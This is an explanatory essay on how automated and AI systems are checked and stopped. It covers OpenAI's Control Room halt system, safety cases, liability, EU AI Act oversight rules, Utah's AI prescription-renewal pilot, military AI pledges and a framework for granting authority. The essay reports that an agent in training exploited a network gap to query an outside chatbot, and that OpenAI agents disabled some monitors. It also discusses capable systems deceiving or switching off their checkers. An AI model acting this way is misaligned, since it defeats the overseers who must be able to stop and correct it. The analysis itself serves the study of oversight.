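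A badly designed circuit breaker can make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 percent drop and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent drop. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had a reason to sell before the market shut. It closed early on two of the breaker's first four trading days, and regulators suspended the breaker.

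A market-wide circuit breaker doesn't protect a firm from its own software. In August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, because it had no automatic limit that compared its total position with its capital.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a comparable stop for the company's research models, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that every research job needs permission for each request for more model output, and that once Control Room marks a job as stopped, its next request fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because computers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches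 it off or tampers with it, the system fails closed, meaning that the models refuse all such requests.

Deciding to stop an AI system can take much longer than stopping it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the timeline of an incident on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job until two and a half hours had passed. In August, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this was one of those alerts, staff took about five times as long as they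 should have. Jobs now stop automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

### Arguing for safety in advance

Halting a system quickly is less useful if nobody has established that it was safe to start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

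OpenAI wants these judgments to eventually rest on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be difficult.

Safety cases can fail even in established industries. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", so they missed the hazard the exercise should have found. OpenAI has a similar problem of independence. Outsiders test its most capable models before release, but an internal advisory group can review the decisions at each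 stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### Making errors cost somebody something

These checks cost money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. A company will pay for checks more readily if errors are expensive.

Suppose an audit costs a company $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm to its customers. If the company had to compensate every victim in full, the audit would be worth buying. But if only one victim in ten wins compensation, the audit saves the company just $500,000, so the company has a financial reason to skip it. The audit pays for itself only if at least one victim in five wins compensation.

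Liability works poorly when people don't know that a system harmed them or can't prove it. It also fails when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets, since nobody can collect the rest. Compulsory insurance helps with this shortfall, up to the policy's limit.

Liability can also encourage people to hide mistakes. American aviation partly avoids this through a confidential reporting scheme NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and promptly reports it can usually escape a penalty. A regulator could do something similar for AI by punishing a concealed fault much more heavily than one the company reported early.

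### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and to halt it with a stop button or similar control. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

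Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of what a human overseer needs. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors overseers must catch or a maximum caseload, so a system could meet its design requirements and still have a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The Act also exempts systems exclusively for military use.

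Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed most of them. The postponed obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

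### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system made by the company Doctronic take over prescription renewals from doctors in stages. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

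Much of the protection comes from limits on what the system may do. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The list of drugs it can renew has 191 common drugs according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and 192 according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic left out injectable drugs. If the system wrongly refuses a renewal, the patient usually has to go back to a doctor. A wrong renewal lasts 90 days at most, which can still be long enough to do serious harm.

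The pilot has three phases:

- In phase 1, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every renewal. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* says that physicians will review the output for the first 250 patients.
- In phase 2, Doctronic will check the AI's decision in 10 percent of cases.
- In phase 3, it will check cases at random.

The system will therefore hold authority in the strict sense only from phase 2. If reviewers then recognise 60 percent of the errors they see, as in the audit example, the system will make about 17 wrong renewals on average before they find one.

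The published results cover the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewal for 720. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of these and asked for more information on the rest, about 65. A second physician usually thought the extra information was unnecessary, which left about 22 renewals that neither physician accepted. When the system declined on clinical grounds, physicians thought it was too cautious 31 percent of the time.

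The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. One of Doctronic's founders says the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients the system wrongly turned away, but might also let through renewals it should have stopped.

A bigger concern is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the physician wouldn't know about it either, so the two could easily agree on a mistake. The patient's existing health record could provide an independent source of information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the record, weighing the advantages against the information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions.

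After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) found out about the agreement only afterwards, and in April it sent a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot going and later set up a joint working group with the board. The board might have been a useful check if it had known about the agreement beforehand.

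The pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after it began. By October, Utah had pilots with three other companies, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### Promises of human control over weapons

Governments have mostly promised human control of military decisions without explaining how it would work. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The promise covers the final decision but not the warnings that inform it. The satellite system that gave Petrov his false alarm would have met this standard, because people still had to decide what to do.

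In November 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two had reached a broader agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that such systems shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

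In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). But Voice of America reported in November that the agreement Bessent described didn't appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

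Human involvement is a weak standard. The strike on the school in Minab would have met it, since commanders approved the targets. The word "major" also leaves room for automated strikes that a government considers minor. Neither country can easily check on the other, because satellite images can show missile silos but not whether an officer read a list of targets before approving it. A stronger promise would specify how much time an officer has for each target and which independent source the officer must consult.

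### How much authority to give

An organisation that is deciding how much authority to give a system can ask four questions about each kind of decision.

1. Can someone undo the worst plausible error? If not, there has to be a check before the action. Audits, appeals and liability come too late.
2. Is there time for the check to work before the harm? If not, the check has to be automatic, or the system needs a safe default such as stopping. If neither is possible, the system shouldn't decide.
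3. Will somebody find out whether the decision was right, including when the system refuses or does nothing? If not, the system can't build up a record that would justify more authority.
4. Does the checker have separate information and nothing to lose by finding an error? If not, the check may simply repeat the system's mistake.

If all four answers are favourable, the system can decide alone, provided it is audited enough that 1/(*s* × *h*) is a tolerable number of errors. If errors are irreversible but there is time for an independent check, the system can decide subject to approval. If people can't learn how its decisions turn out, or have no independent way to check them, it should only advise. After a major software update, the system should return to a lower level of authority for a while, because its record comes from the old version.

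Here is how the questions apply to two decisions, stopping somebody's welfare benefit and striking a building.

| Question | Stopping a benefit | Striking a building |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the worst error? | Largely, if payments continue during an appeal | No |
| Is there time for a check? | Yes, usually weeks | Usually, because a building can't move |
| Will somebody find out? | Yes, if appeal results reach the people who run the system | Often late, or never |
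| Is an independent check available? | Employers' payroll records and a tribunal | A recent photograph and a reviewer with no target quota |
| Suitable authority | Decides subject to approval at first, perhaps alone later | Advises only |

The benefits case shows that whether an error can be reversed depends partly on design. A refund can't undo an eviction or a suicide. But if the agency keeps paying until an appeal is over, most errors can be corrected before the person loses any income. The agency would sometimes pay people who weren't entitled to the money and have to recover what it could.

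Robodebt would have failed the independence requirement, because its averages all came from the same tax figures and the department needed the savings. It also sent letters much too fast for appeals to catch errors in time. If an appeal takes eight weeks, an agency that sends 20,000 letters a week has sent 160,000 before the first result arrives. Under this procedure, the department would have sent a few hundred letters and waited for the appeal results.

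The Minab strike is a clearer case. The hurry came largely from the commanders' schedule, since the school would still have been there after someone took a new photograph. The system could suggest the building as a target, but a person would have to decide using a source the system hadn't supplied. If nobody could get such a source in time, the strike would have to wait.

Defence against incoming missiles is harder, because waiting can also kill people. For decades, armed forces have used missile defences that can fire automatically. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A device on the aircraft should have identified it as friendly, but British investigators thought the device had probably failed. The procedure would allow automatic fire only within tight limits, for example in airspace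 closed to friendly aircraft. Nuclear launch decisions cannot be limited in this way and do badly on all four questions, so a system should at most advise on them.

### When a system outruns its checks

The main objection to relying on outside checks is that they may stop working as AI systems become faster or more capable than the people and programs that check them. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions during a 35-second halt and nine million in two and a half hours, which is more than any human team could review.

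The usual answer is to have AI systems do the checking. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Its simple detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This solves the speed problem, but a checker that resembles the system it checks may make the same mistakes, much as the copied targeting database would repeat the original's errors. A very capable system might also learn to deceive the checker or switch it off. OpenAI's agents have already disabled some monitors, though not necessarily to escape them.

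Some checks don't need to be as clever as the system they constrain. A bank can freeze an account when the balance drops too fast, without understanding the trades. A stop that fails closed doesn't have to predict what a model will do. But even simple barriers depend on people anticipating every way around them. The agent that reached the outside chatbot in September found a route that OpenAI's engineers had overlooked.

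Giving the machine an internal state to regulate wouldn't avoid this difficulty, because people would still have to check that the internal signal worked, and they would still be slower and less capable than the machine.

An organisation can respond by limiting the system's authority to what the organisation's checks can handle, and reducing that authority when the system speeds up. For a benefits agency, this mostly means a longer queue. It is much harder in a war, because an army that expects its enemy's systems to respond in seconds will be tempted to drop a check that takes an hour, and the agreement Bessent described gives neither side a way to confirm that the other has kept it.
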